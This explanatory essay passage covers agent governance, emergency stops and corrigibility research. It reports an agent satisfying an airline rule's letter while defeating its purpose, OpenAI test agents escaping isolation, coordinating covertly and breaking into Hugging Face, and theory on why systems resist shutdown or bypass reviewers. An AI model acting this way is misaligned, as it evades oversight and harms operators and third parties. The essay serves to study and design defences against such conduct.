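Even a rule that seems easy to program, such as updating the operating system every four months, can need many exceptions. Kephart reports that IBM researchers who watched administrators at work found all sorts of reasons to postpone an update, such as doubts about whether other software would still run or a system too busy to shut down. He concluded that writing policy would be much more iterative than many had imagined. The operator can prepare for gaps in the policy by choosing what happens when no rule applies. If the system allows the action by default, the gaps cause damage. Referring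 the action to a person instead causes delays but shows the buyer where the gaps are.

An agent can also comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose. In one τ²-bench task, an airline's policy forbids changes to the cheapest class of ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse a customer who wants a different flight. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed upgrades to a better class, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure, while Anthropic called the solution legitimate. Who is right depends on why the airline has the rule. The upgrade fee achieves the aim if the airline wants people to pay more for flexibility, but the agent has found a way around the rule if the airline wants to stop late changes to its cheapest bookings. An enforcement point would have allowed both steps, since each complied with the policy. Writing down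 the purpose next to each rule would help an auditor judge such cases afterwards.

### When every action complies

Sometimes no single action is wrong but the total is. In a simulation of lending, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, show how this can happen. Their 200 automated lenders assess two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, so the lenders' estimates for it are less certain. Each lender uses a cautious score:

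cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

In every decision, every lender follows the local rule that applicants with the same score must be treated equally. But the simulation's uncertainty figure is 0.65 for applicants with short histories and 0.30 for the others, so at a caution setting of 0.3 the formula deducts 0.195 from the first group and 0.09 from the second. The lenders also become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. At a setting of 1, the deductions would be 0.65 and 0.30, and the gap between the groups would more than triple.

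Over 400 simulated rounds, the gap in approval rates between groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any lender breaking the local rule. The gap stayed at 5.2 points when the researchers added a monitor that reduced the lenders' authority and corrected their behaviour once the overall gap passed 5 points. The monitor was idealised because it measured the true gap immediately, whereas a real bank would have delays and incomplete data about who belongs to which group. The simulation proves that checking every decision against a local rule can miss this problem completely, but it doesn't show how often banks have it.

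The remedy is a rule about totals and patterns, which the enforcement point can't apply by looking at one action at a time. In a second simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared the actual mix of actions with the expected mix. This gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became visible, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. They designed the simulation so that harmless actions shifted first, which favours comparing mixes. For the wholesaler, a comparable rule might limit any one supplier's share of purchases. Otherwise, an agent that always picks the cheapest approved supplier could make the company dependent on a single firm, even if each order is sensible on its own.

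### Conflicts and outdated rules

Two reasonable policies can be impossible to satisfy together. Kephart gives the example of a database that must answer a certain number of queries per minute and also make a full backup every 24 hours. One part of the software calculates that the queries need 25% more bandwidth and 10% more memory. Another calculates that the backup must start now, at high priority, to finish in time. The two plans may conflict, but the system can have trouble detecting the conflict because they use different terms.

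AgentBound's principle that the strictest verdict wins resolves conflicts between a permission and a prohibition, but not between two duties. Suppose the wholesaler must never run out of paper and must buy only from approved suppliers. If every approved supplier has sold out, blocking an order from an unapproved supplier satisfies the second policy but breaks the first. Whoever writes the policies has to rank them in advance or have the system refer the conflict to a person.

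Rules also become outdated. A price ceiling of $30 a box is sensible when paper costs $27. If the market price rises to $33, the enforcement point blocks every order, and somebody will soon complain. If it falls to $20, the system can overpay by half and nobody notices, because nothing stops working. Ghoroghi has a similar worry about buildings, where a rule based on the past climate may permit future failures. An expiry date forces someone to review a rule even when it causes no complaints.

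### Signing what the system drafted

Revising all these rules takes work, and the system itself is the obvious helper. It has a record of which orders were blocked and can draft an amendment in seconds. The buyer then has to approve text that the system wrote, which may be hard to read. A machine-checkable policy is code, and in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, even programmers left most of the hidden errors in an agent's code unfixed. Most buyers aren't programmers, and there is little reason to expect them to do better, though nobody seems to have measured how well people review amendments to an agent's own rules.

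AgentCity checks that every setting in the new rule matches the proposal that won the vote. This guarantees that the software runs what the voters approved, though they may not have understood it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would require evidence for an amendment, the approval of the rule's owner, tests for unwanted side effects and a plan for undoing the change. They also suggest trying the amendment on past data, which seems the most useful step for someone who can't follow the code.

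Suppose the system proposes to treat a supplier as approved if it belongs to the same corporate group as an approved one. The wholesaler can apply the old and new rules to last month's 30,000 orders and list the ones whose outcomes differ. If there are twelve, the buyer can look at each of them. The buyer can judge the amendment more easily from this list than from its wording, provided that someone other than the system produces the list.

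Past orders can still be a poor guide to the new rule's effects, because the system placed them under the old one. Once the new rule is in force, the system may search every corporate group for cheap sellers it would never have considered before. The buyer could approve the amendment for a month, have the auditor check the first orders under it, and let it lapse unless the results justify renewing it.

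## How does an emergency stop work, and why does it fail in practice?

Changing a policy takes hours or days, even when the buyer knows what to change. If the wholesaler's system starts ordering the wrong goods at 20 orders a minute, someone has to stop it before looking for the cause. Factory machines have a red stop button for this purpose, and most of the rules for that button also apply to software.

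### The red button

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must trigger the stop, which has to work at all times and override whatever the machine is doing, except for protective functions such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. The machine then stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and ISO wants someone to inspect it before the reset. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate command.

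ISO also requires that emergency stops be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to wonder whether stopping the machine will make it drop its load. The designer must ensure in advance that the stop creates no new danger.

A factory may not use the emergency stop button as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. In an earlier edition of its standard, ISO (1996) called the button a "backup measure". The button does nothing until someone notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it, whereas a guard over a blade protects people the whole time. In a self-governing system, the checks at the enforcement point are the equivalent of the guard.

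Under IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, a category 0 stop cuts a machine's power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on for braking and cuts it only when the machine is at a standstill. Designers use a risk assessment to choose between them. A heavy saw blade, for example, can keep spinning for a long time without power, so braking it first may be safer. *E-Stop*, by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, adds that an emergency stop doesn't always cut the electricity, since its purpose is to end the dangerous movement.

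An immediate stop kills an agent's processes in the middle of whatever they are doing. A controlled stop first lets the agent finish the payment it has started and record the result. This leaves fewer payments half-finished or unrecorded, but it works only while the software still responds properly. A controlled stop therefore needs a deadline, perhaps ten seconds, after which something outside the agent kills its processes anyway.

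### Stopping an agent step by step

A large AI system runs on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still says, in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at any time. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the NCSC's warning that ending the AI process may not be enough, and that operators may also have to restrict network access and interrupt the link between the agent and its model.

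For the wholesaler, a complete stop would go like this:

1. Block new tasks. The harness stops responding to low-stock alerts, emails and scheduled jobs. The operator also clears the queue, because queued jobs and tool calls could resume later, as NHIMG notes in its guidance on the accounts that software uses.
2. End the running processes. These include sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent has started to do part of the work, such as comparing prices.
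3. Withdraw the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and open login sessions. If a process is still running somewhere, it can then no longer log in to place an order.
4. Cut the network connection and the link to the model. Without the model, nothing produces new tool calls, and without the network, none can get out.
5. Deal with the actions already sent. Someone lists the orders that have gone out and decides which to cancel.
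6. Keep the records. If the clean-up destroys the logs, nobody may ever find the cause. The NCSC recommends logs that nobody can alter, and DW reports that a proposed American law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require forensic records.
7. Confirm that nothing still runs. The operator looks for new orders at the suppliers, recent logins and continued use of the model. The agent's own report that it has stopped proves little.

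One command should do everything up to cutting the network, in keeping with ISO's rule that a single human action starts an emergency stop, because a person working through a checklist under pressure is likely to miss something. Cancelling orders and checking for anything still running take human judgment, but there is more time for these steps once the command has run.

A "stop" typed into a chat window reaches the model as one more piece of text, so it is not an emergency stop. The safety researcher in Yan's account had this problem when her agent, OpenClaw, began deleting her inbox. According to the news site AI Productivity, she sent three messages from her phone, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", and the deletions continued. She had to run to her computer to end the process. The steps above don't rely on the model following an instruction, which is an advantage even if the system never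 resists being stopped.

### Orders already placed

Suppose the system begins ordering far too much toner at 9:55, at its fastest permitted pace. The buyer notices at 10:00 and triggers the stop at 10:05, by which time 200 orders have gone out. The stop prevents further orders but doesn't cancel the 200 that suppliers have already received. Some suppliers have accepted them, so the wholesaler may have a contract to honour. Others may have started packing.

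Somebody has to request each cancellation, and the system that could have done it in seconds is switched off. A small separate program could send the requests instead. It would need a list of every order with the supplier's reference number, stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't work.

The hardest orders to sort out are those in progress when the system stops. It may have sent an order without recording the supplier's confirmation. After a restart, it would find no record of a purchase and order the same goods again. Programmers usually prevent this by giving every order a unique number before sending it, so the supplier's software can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

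The wholesaler can also hold every order for ten minutes before releasing it to the supplier. In the example, all 200 orders would still be at the enforcement point at 10:05, so the stop could discard them. Office supplies can nearly always wait ten minutes, but a share purchase or an emergency repair can't.

### When nobody knows that a stop is needed

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing a problem, but a self-governing system normally runs without anyone watching. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, asks organisations whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The same question applies to a malfunction. The NCSC suggests running trials during office hours, when more people are around, and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

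Operators can use software to watch for trouble, but it misses a lot. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of them every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, and an ordinary malfunction may be easier to spot because it isn't disguised. Some products also give operators little to review. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in their index had detailed logs of each action, with the model's reasoning, and another six had only summarised reasoning.

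The wholesaler's one easy warning sign is the rate of orders. Its system places 1,000 a day, an average of less than one a minute, so 100 in five minutes would be a good reason for an alarm. But this alarm won't go off if the system buys slightly the wrong thing at its usual pace, and the mistake may be discovered only in an audit or when the boxes arrive.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August 2026 that detection after the fact "will not be enough". An emergency stop limits damage only once somebody triggers it, so any delay can let more damage occur.

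### Who may stop it, and what a false alarm costs

Anyone within reach of the red button in a factory can press it, but people in an office may not know whether they are allowed to stop an AI system. If the night supervisor at the warehouse sees a strange series of orders, she may think the decision to stop the purchasing system belongs to the purchasing manager, who is asleep. The NCSC recommends naming the people or groups responsible for an agent's activity. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software company Checkmarx says that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

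The wholesaler could let anyone on duty stop the system but allow only the purchasing manager to restart it, because a mistaken stop is usually easy to correct, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original damage.

People with clear authority may still hesitate, because a false alarm has a cost and they may get the blame for it. Waiting has a cost too. If someone takes 30 minutes to decide while the system runs at full pace and places the largest orders allowed, the wholesaler commits

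30 minutes × 20 orders a minute × $2,000 = $1.2 million

unless a spending limit blocks the orders first. Every one of these 600 orders would comply with the price ceiling and the pace limit. This is the worst case. With orders of the average size, $200, half an hour at full pace comes to $120,000.

The buyer can compare this with the cost of a needless stop. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping now would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile if

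*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

On an ordinary day, a half-hour pause delays about 20 orders. If that costs $500 in staff time and late deliveries, and the wholesaler would otherwise lose the full $120,000, pausing breaks even when *p* is about 0.4%. The wholesaler should therefore stop even if only one alarm in 200 is real. The threshold is higher if it can return most of the goods, but even if it recovers 90% of the money, one real alarm in 20 is enough to justify stopping.

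The calculation is so lopsided because pausing office supplies does little harm. In a hospital, a needless stop could cost far more than $500. People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false, so an alarm that goes off ten times a day needs fixing even if the calculation justifies each stop.

The person on duty has different incentives from the wholesaler. If she stops the system needlessly, everyone can see that she did it, but if she waits too long, the loss looks like the system's fault. The wholesaler can correct for this by promising not to reprimand anyone who raises a false alarm in good faith.

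### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that describes what its staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
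|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, withdrew credentials, rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
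| 11–13 July | No alert about the break-in at Hugging Face, then under way | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents might be responsible | Stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face, began containment |
| 23–25 July | – | Reported the model family's workloads shut down, then stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
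| 29 July | Found one more version from the same family still running | Shut it down |

The alert that led to containment came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI shut down the last known version ten days after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Staff noticed early signs on three occasions before the break-in, so a lack of alerts explains only part of the delay. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the activity to a test but saw no reason to end it. The test measured hacking skills, so suspicious network traffic may well have looked like expected behaviour. On 5 July they repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of messages between agents that another team had observed in May.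 The people who could have ordered a halt lacked the information to justify one. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

In the first hours of 20 July, once OpenAI understood what had happened, responders disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Because agents can create accounts like these, withdrawing the credentials they were given may not be enough. The same day, OpenAI blocked the test from running and initially cut all outbound network access for the affected research workloads. The full extent of the agents' unauthorised activity took longer to emerge. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October.

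OpenAI has since changed its procedure. AI monitors read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination when nobody answers, tools to halt tests of a given type across the company, and clearer rules about who may order a pause or approve a restart. Axios quotes OpenAI's aim as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

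The most valuable change is probably the new default. On 27 June, the default was to continue unless someone argued for stopping. Under the new rule, the default is to stop unless someone shows that the alert is false, and the 27 June alert was genuine. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

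The new limits would still be too slow for some operators. They allow thirty minutes for the notification and thirty for the decision, and in that hour the wholesaler's system could commit $2.4 million. The UK government is also worried that serious agent incidents could unfold faster than the emergencies that existing response mechanisms are designed for, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

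The wholesaler can instead let software pause the system first and then call the buyer. Automatic responses can also do damage, so the NCSC's Dave Chismon, in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, recommends identifying the lowest-risk actions and automating those. Pausing new orders for half an hour is low-risk, but disconnecting the whole warehouse from the network is not, because the loading docks and delivery vans may depend on the connection.

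### When the stop reaches only part of the system

The version that OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long. An operator can stop only the systems it knows are running. It therefore needs a list of all copies, sub-agents and forgotten test versions, and someone has to compare that list with what is running on the computers.

An emergency stop can also fail because it misses some of the system's credentials. NHIMG warns that revocation becomes fragmented when an agent works across several cloud services that each manage their own access. Suppose the wholesaler's system has accounts on 40 suppliers' websites. Disabling its main account at the wholesaler doesn't log it out of those sites, and somebody may have to contact each supplier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC therefore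 recommends credentials that expire quickly. A missed credential that lasts a year could keep working for months, but one that lasts 15 minutes expires within a quarter of an hour, provided the system can't renew it.

An emergency stop can also shut down too much. Some business platforms can only halt every agent at once. If halting the purchasing agent also shuts down customer service, the supervisor has one more reason to hesitate. For machines, ISO addresses this by assigning each emergency stop a predetermined section, called its span of control. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a similar control for agents called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, one agent or an entire company account, and it blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

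Other vendors have been slower, and four autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index had no documented stop. In an undated post on its website, ServiceNow, a large business software company, said its AI Kill Switch was still a month or two away. In the meantime, it suggested ways to stop agents by hand, starting with cancelling a running workflow from an on-screen menu. That is good enough for one faulty workflow but far too slow for hundreds.

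### When the halt itself does harm

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* describes them stopping abruptly and switching on their hazard lights. At least 100 cars stood in the middle of the road, according to a traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media said some were stuck for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos that appeared to show other vehicles hitting the stationary cars.

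Police blamed a "system failure", and nothing in these accounts suggests that a person ordered the halt. But the cars stopped where they were, as a crude emergency stop would have made them do. A stopped car is dangerous on an elevated road, even though it would be safe in a parking space. For a robotaxi, reaching a safe state would normally mean leaving the traffic lane and letting the passengers out at the roadside, which requires the car to keep working for another minute or so. This is the reasoning behind a category 1 stop.

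Stopping many vehicles at once adds to the danger, because hundreds of stalled cars can keep an ambulance from getting through. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and robotaxis from Waymo's local fleet, which numbered 800 to 1,000, blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the head of the city's emergency management department, who complained that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves.

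An agent's designer has to define the safe state for each kind of work. An agent that controls the cooling in a cold store should leave the thermostats at a fixed temperature when it stops, rather than switch the cooling off. For the wholesaler's system, the safe state would be no new orders, a complete list of those already sent, and stock records that people can still open.

That state is safe only for a limited time, because the warehouse runs out of paper after a few days without purchasing. If a buyer needs five minutes to place an order by hand, a normal day's 1,000 orders take about 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people. The wholesaler probably doesn't have ten spare buyers, so it needs a list of essential products and a few people who still know how to order them. Without that fallback, the manager comes under more pressure every hour to restart the system before anyone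 has found the fault.

### Practising the stop

An operator that has never used its emergency stop doesn't know whether it works. The SANS Institute asks organisations how long it would take them to replace every credential, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper". A plan may list an account that no longer exists or omit the one that matters, and the organisation will only discover this by trying the plan.

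Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Agents would get no system access until they passed. The drills would also test agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can't show whether a stop reaches all of them. Agents can act together even when they are supposed to work separately, as about 700 of some 1,200 did in the attack on Hugging Face.

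The wholesaler could run a drill every month in a quiet hour:

1. Someone sets up a dummy supplier and has the system place harmless test orders with it at full pace.
2. The alarm goes off without warning to the person on duty, who has to decide whether to stop the system.
3. After the stop, a colleague counts the orders that still arrive at the dummy supplier.
4. The colleague tries the old credentials, looks for processes still running and checks that the logs are complete.
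5. The purchasing manager restarts the system, and the wholesaler checks that it doesn't repeat any orders.

The useful result of a drill is the time from the alarm to the last order. If it is four minutes, a real failure could cost the wholesaler up to 4 × 20 × $2,000 = $160,000 after the alarm. The wholesaler can then decide whether to shorten the delay or lower the permitted pace. Some drills should take place at night, when a lone supervisor may react much more slowly than the daytime staff.

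Each drill interrupts purchasing, and a badly prepared one could send real orders. People may also mistake a genuine alarm for another exercise, so the rule has to be that they stop the system either way. A drill tests only the system that existed on the day. If the wholesaler connects a new supplier's website after a drill, nobody knows whether the stop reaches it until somebody tests it.

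## Will the AI system accept being stopped?

An emergency stop can fail even when the system doesn't resist. Since at least 2008, researchers have debated whether a capable system would have a reason to resist, and whether its designers could remove that reason.

### Why most goals favour staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. It doesn't need a built-in fear of death to do this. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it chooses actions by how much good chess they lead to, it will rate staying on above being off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could easily follow this logic, but that some very smart people still disputed it.

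The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal besides chess. If the wholesaler's system aims to keep the shelves full, every hour it spends switched off risks an empty shelf. Philosophers call staying switched on an "instrumentally convergent" goal because it helps to achieve many different final goals.

The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by their expected results, that it can foresee a stop and act to prevent it, and that nothing else it values weighs against staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the last assumption. A system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and showing that staying on serves one of them doesn't show that it serves them all together. He is right, but somebody still has to design the system to value something that weighs against staying on, and early theoretical attempts to do so went badly.

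### Paying a system to accept the stop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Corrigibility*. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems.

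They then studied a small part of this, a system with a stop button, and tried rewarding the system for shutting down. Suppose a system expects to score 100 points from a day's work, and its designer also awards points for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If the award is 60 points, the system loses 40 points with every press, so it has a reason to prevent the press. If the award is 140 points, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only an award of exactly 100 points avoids both problems, and it stops working as soon as the expected score changes. If a supplier's large discount raises the value of the day's work to 130 points, the system again has a reason to stay on.

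Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique keeps adjusting the award so that it always equals the score the system would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept a worse result in its work just to make a press more or less likely. But they also found two faults.

The system won't make any effort to keep the emergency stop working. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machines respond to the stop button would take slightly longer. The system skips the extra work because the adjusted award compensates it fully even if the machines keep running after a stop.

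The other fault is that the system can have a reason to press its own stop button. Suppose it scores 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The system could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The award for a press rises to match that score, so building the arm is worth 10 points whichever way the coin lands, and the system builds it.

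Soares and colleagues also rejected the obvious remedy of penalising the system for deceiving people or blocking the button. A system with a reason to resist would still have a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the remedy to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. A person who reaches for the switch gives the system useful information about what that is.

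The system has an action in mind, which is worth *U* to the human. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to stop it. Acting is worth the average of *U* over all the possibilities, written E[*U*]. Switching off is worth 0. If the system defers to a rational human, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the better of the other two options:

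E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

On the left, somebody chooses after learning what the action is worth. On the right, the system has to choose beforehand.

Suppose the wholesaler's system is considering a large order of discontinued toner. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the order is worth +10 to the company and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
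- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. The system accepts the stop without an extra award because it infers from the stop that the order was bad.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad. A good order goes ahead only with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one slips through with probability *e*:

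0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only while *e* is below 0.4. The limit gets tighter as the system becomes more confident.

| System's confidence that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Deferring is better while the human's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | below 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | below 10% |
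| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | below 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the system does better by deferring only when the human is wrong less often than the system expects to be wrong itself. Once the system is certain it is right, deferring to a faultless human is no better than acting, and deferring to anyone who might make a mistake is worse. This is the model's main weakness as a guide to safety, because an operator most needs the stop when the system is confident and wrong.

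Reviewers give the system a reason to avoid them only when they mistakenly stop good actions. If a reviewer approves everything, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, so the system neither gains nor loses by asking. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best approval screen refused 14.2% of legitimate requests and approved 24.2% of unsafe ones. For the toner order, deferring to them would be worth 6 × 0.858 − 4 × 0.242, or about 4.2, compared with 2 for acting. For a routine order that the system rates 99.5% likely to be good, deferring is worth only about 8.5, compared with 9.9 for acting. A system built to this design would therefore have a reason to bypass those reviewers on routine orders.

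Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people mostly get important decisions right and make their mistakes in close calls. If the system's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve, with average μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*

*R* measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the system's best guess. Deferring is attractive when the system is uncertain and the human's decisions are informative, but not when those decisions are effectively random. The paper's example is a self-driving car carrying only a toddler, which should not offer the child an off switch.

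A designer can't solve the problem by making the system doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it really knew. A purchasing system that was unsure about every order would refer all 1,000 to the buyer, who would be back to approving each one.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The system may misunderstand even a good reviewer's answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears her answer with probability *m*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*m*, so asking becomes the worse choice once Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of answers.

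Neth also questions whether an advanced system would always value information. The proof assumes that the system maximises its average result and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Designers may prefer a more cautious system that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a system can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. No real system has enough computing power to revise its beliefs exactly every time.

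The system may also have sources of information other than the human. If the system could learn the buyer's preferences from sales records, it might do better by preventing the stop, studying the records and then deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the system can find out and how accurately it judges its own uncertainty.

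Soares and colleagues raised a more basic objection a year before the off-switch game. A system can be unsure what is good for people and still be sure how to find out. In their example, a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tries to stop the drugging by turning it off. It would treat their protest as information about how satisfied they are now, when they mean that its whole method is wrong.

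The human and the system may also have different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cases where each side has private information, and found that even a system that shares the human's goals can have a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the wholesaler's system has read that its only toner supplier closes tonight, so it orders 400 boxes. The night supervisor sees only an absurdly large order and reaches for the emergency stop. The system has good reason to expect her to stop an order she would approve if she knew about the closure.

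The system could explain itself, but she may have no time to check the explanation, and a faulty system could give an equally convincing one, so she can't tell whether the system is right or confidently wrong. The wholesaler is better off with a system that accepts even a mistaken stop, because a needless pause does little harm.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Some systems learn by trial and error, earning points for good results. If someone repeatedly interrupts such a system, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims for a system that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. In the long run, it should learn the same behaviour as it would have without interruptions.

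Whether this happens can depend on a detail of the learning method. Suppose an action earns 1 point and leads to a situation where the best next action is worth 10. A supervisor then interrupts and forces a different action, worth nothing. Two standard methods record different values for the first action, ignoring the usual discount for later points:

- Sarsa adds the value of the next action actually taken: 1 + 0 = 1.
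- Q-learning adds the value of the best next action available: 1 + 10 = 11.

If the supervisor interrupts half the time, Sarsa's estimate will settle at around 6, and the system may start avoiding a good action because it tends to lead to an interruption. Q-learning's estimate stays at 11. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also extended the result to an idealised learner too powerful for any real computer to run. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the general idea as updating the system after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

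Safe interruptibility removes only the lesson that the system would draw from past interruptions. A system that plans ahead can work out what a stop button does even if nobody has ever pressed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore regard their work as complementary, since they study when a system's best plan leaves the off switch working. In their off-switch game, the system learns from a stop that something was wrong with its action. A safely interruptible system learns nothing from a stop, so an operator who stops a bad order would still have to correct the behaviour in some other way.

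### No preference about how long to run

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley looks for a system that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that such a system is hard to build. According to one, a system that expects a better result with the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, given some ordinary-looking assumptions about rational choice.

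Thorstad replies that this describes a system nobody has asked to shut down. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. A request to shut down can likewise change what a system expects from continuing, as in the off-switch game, and a system that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying them. Thornley worries that training may fail to produce a system that cares in this way, so he wants a safeguard that works even if the system's goals are wrong.

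He proposes giving the system preferences only between plans that keep it running for the same length of time. It would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and would choose between them at random. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Lacking a preference in this sense is different from valuing two things exactly equally. Somebody torn between a week in Rome and a new bicycle may still be torn after the shop adds a free bell to the bicycle. If they had valued the two exactly equally, the bell would have made them choose the bicycle. Incomplete preferences therefore avoid the problem with the 100-point award, which failed as soon as either side improved slightly.

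Suppose a system counts completed jobs, and interfering with the stop would take the time of one job. The figures are invented.

| | Chance of an early stop | Jobs done if stopped early | Jobs done if it runs late | Average |
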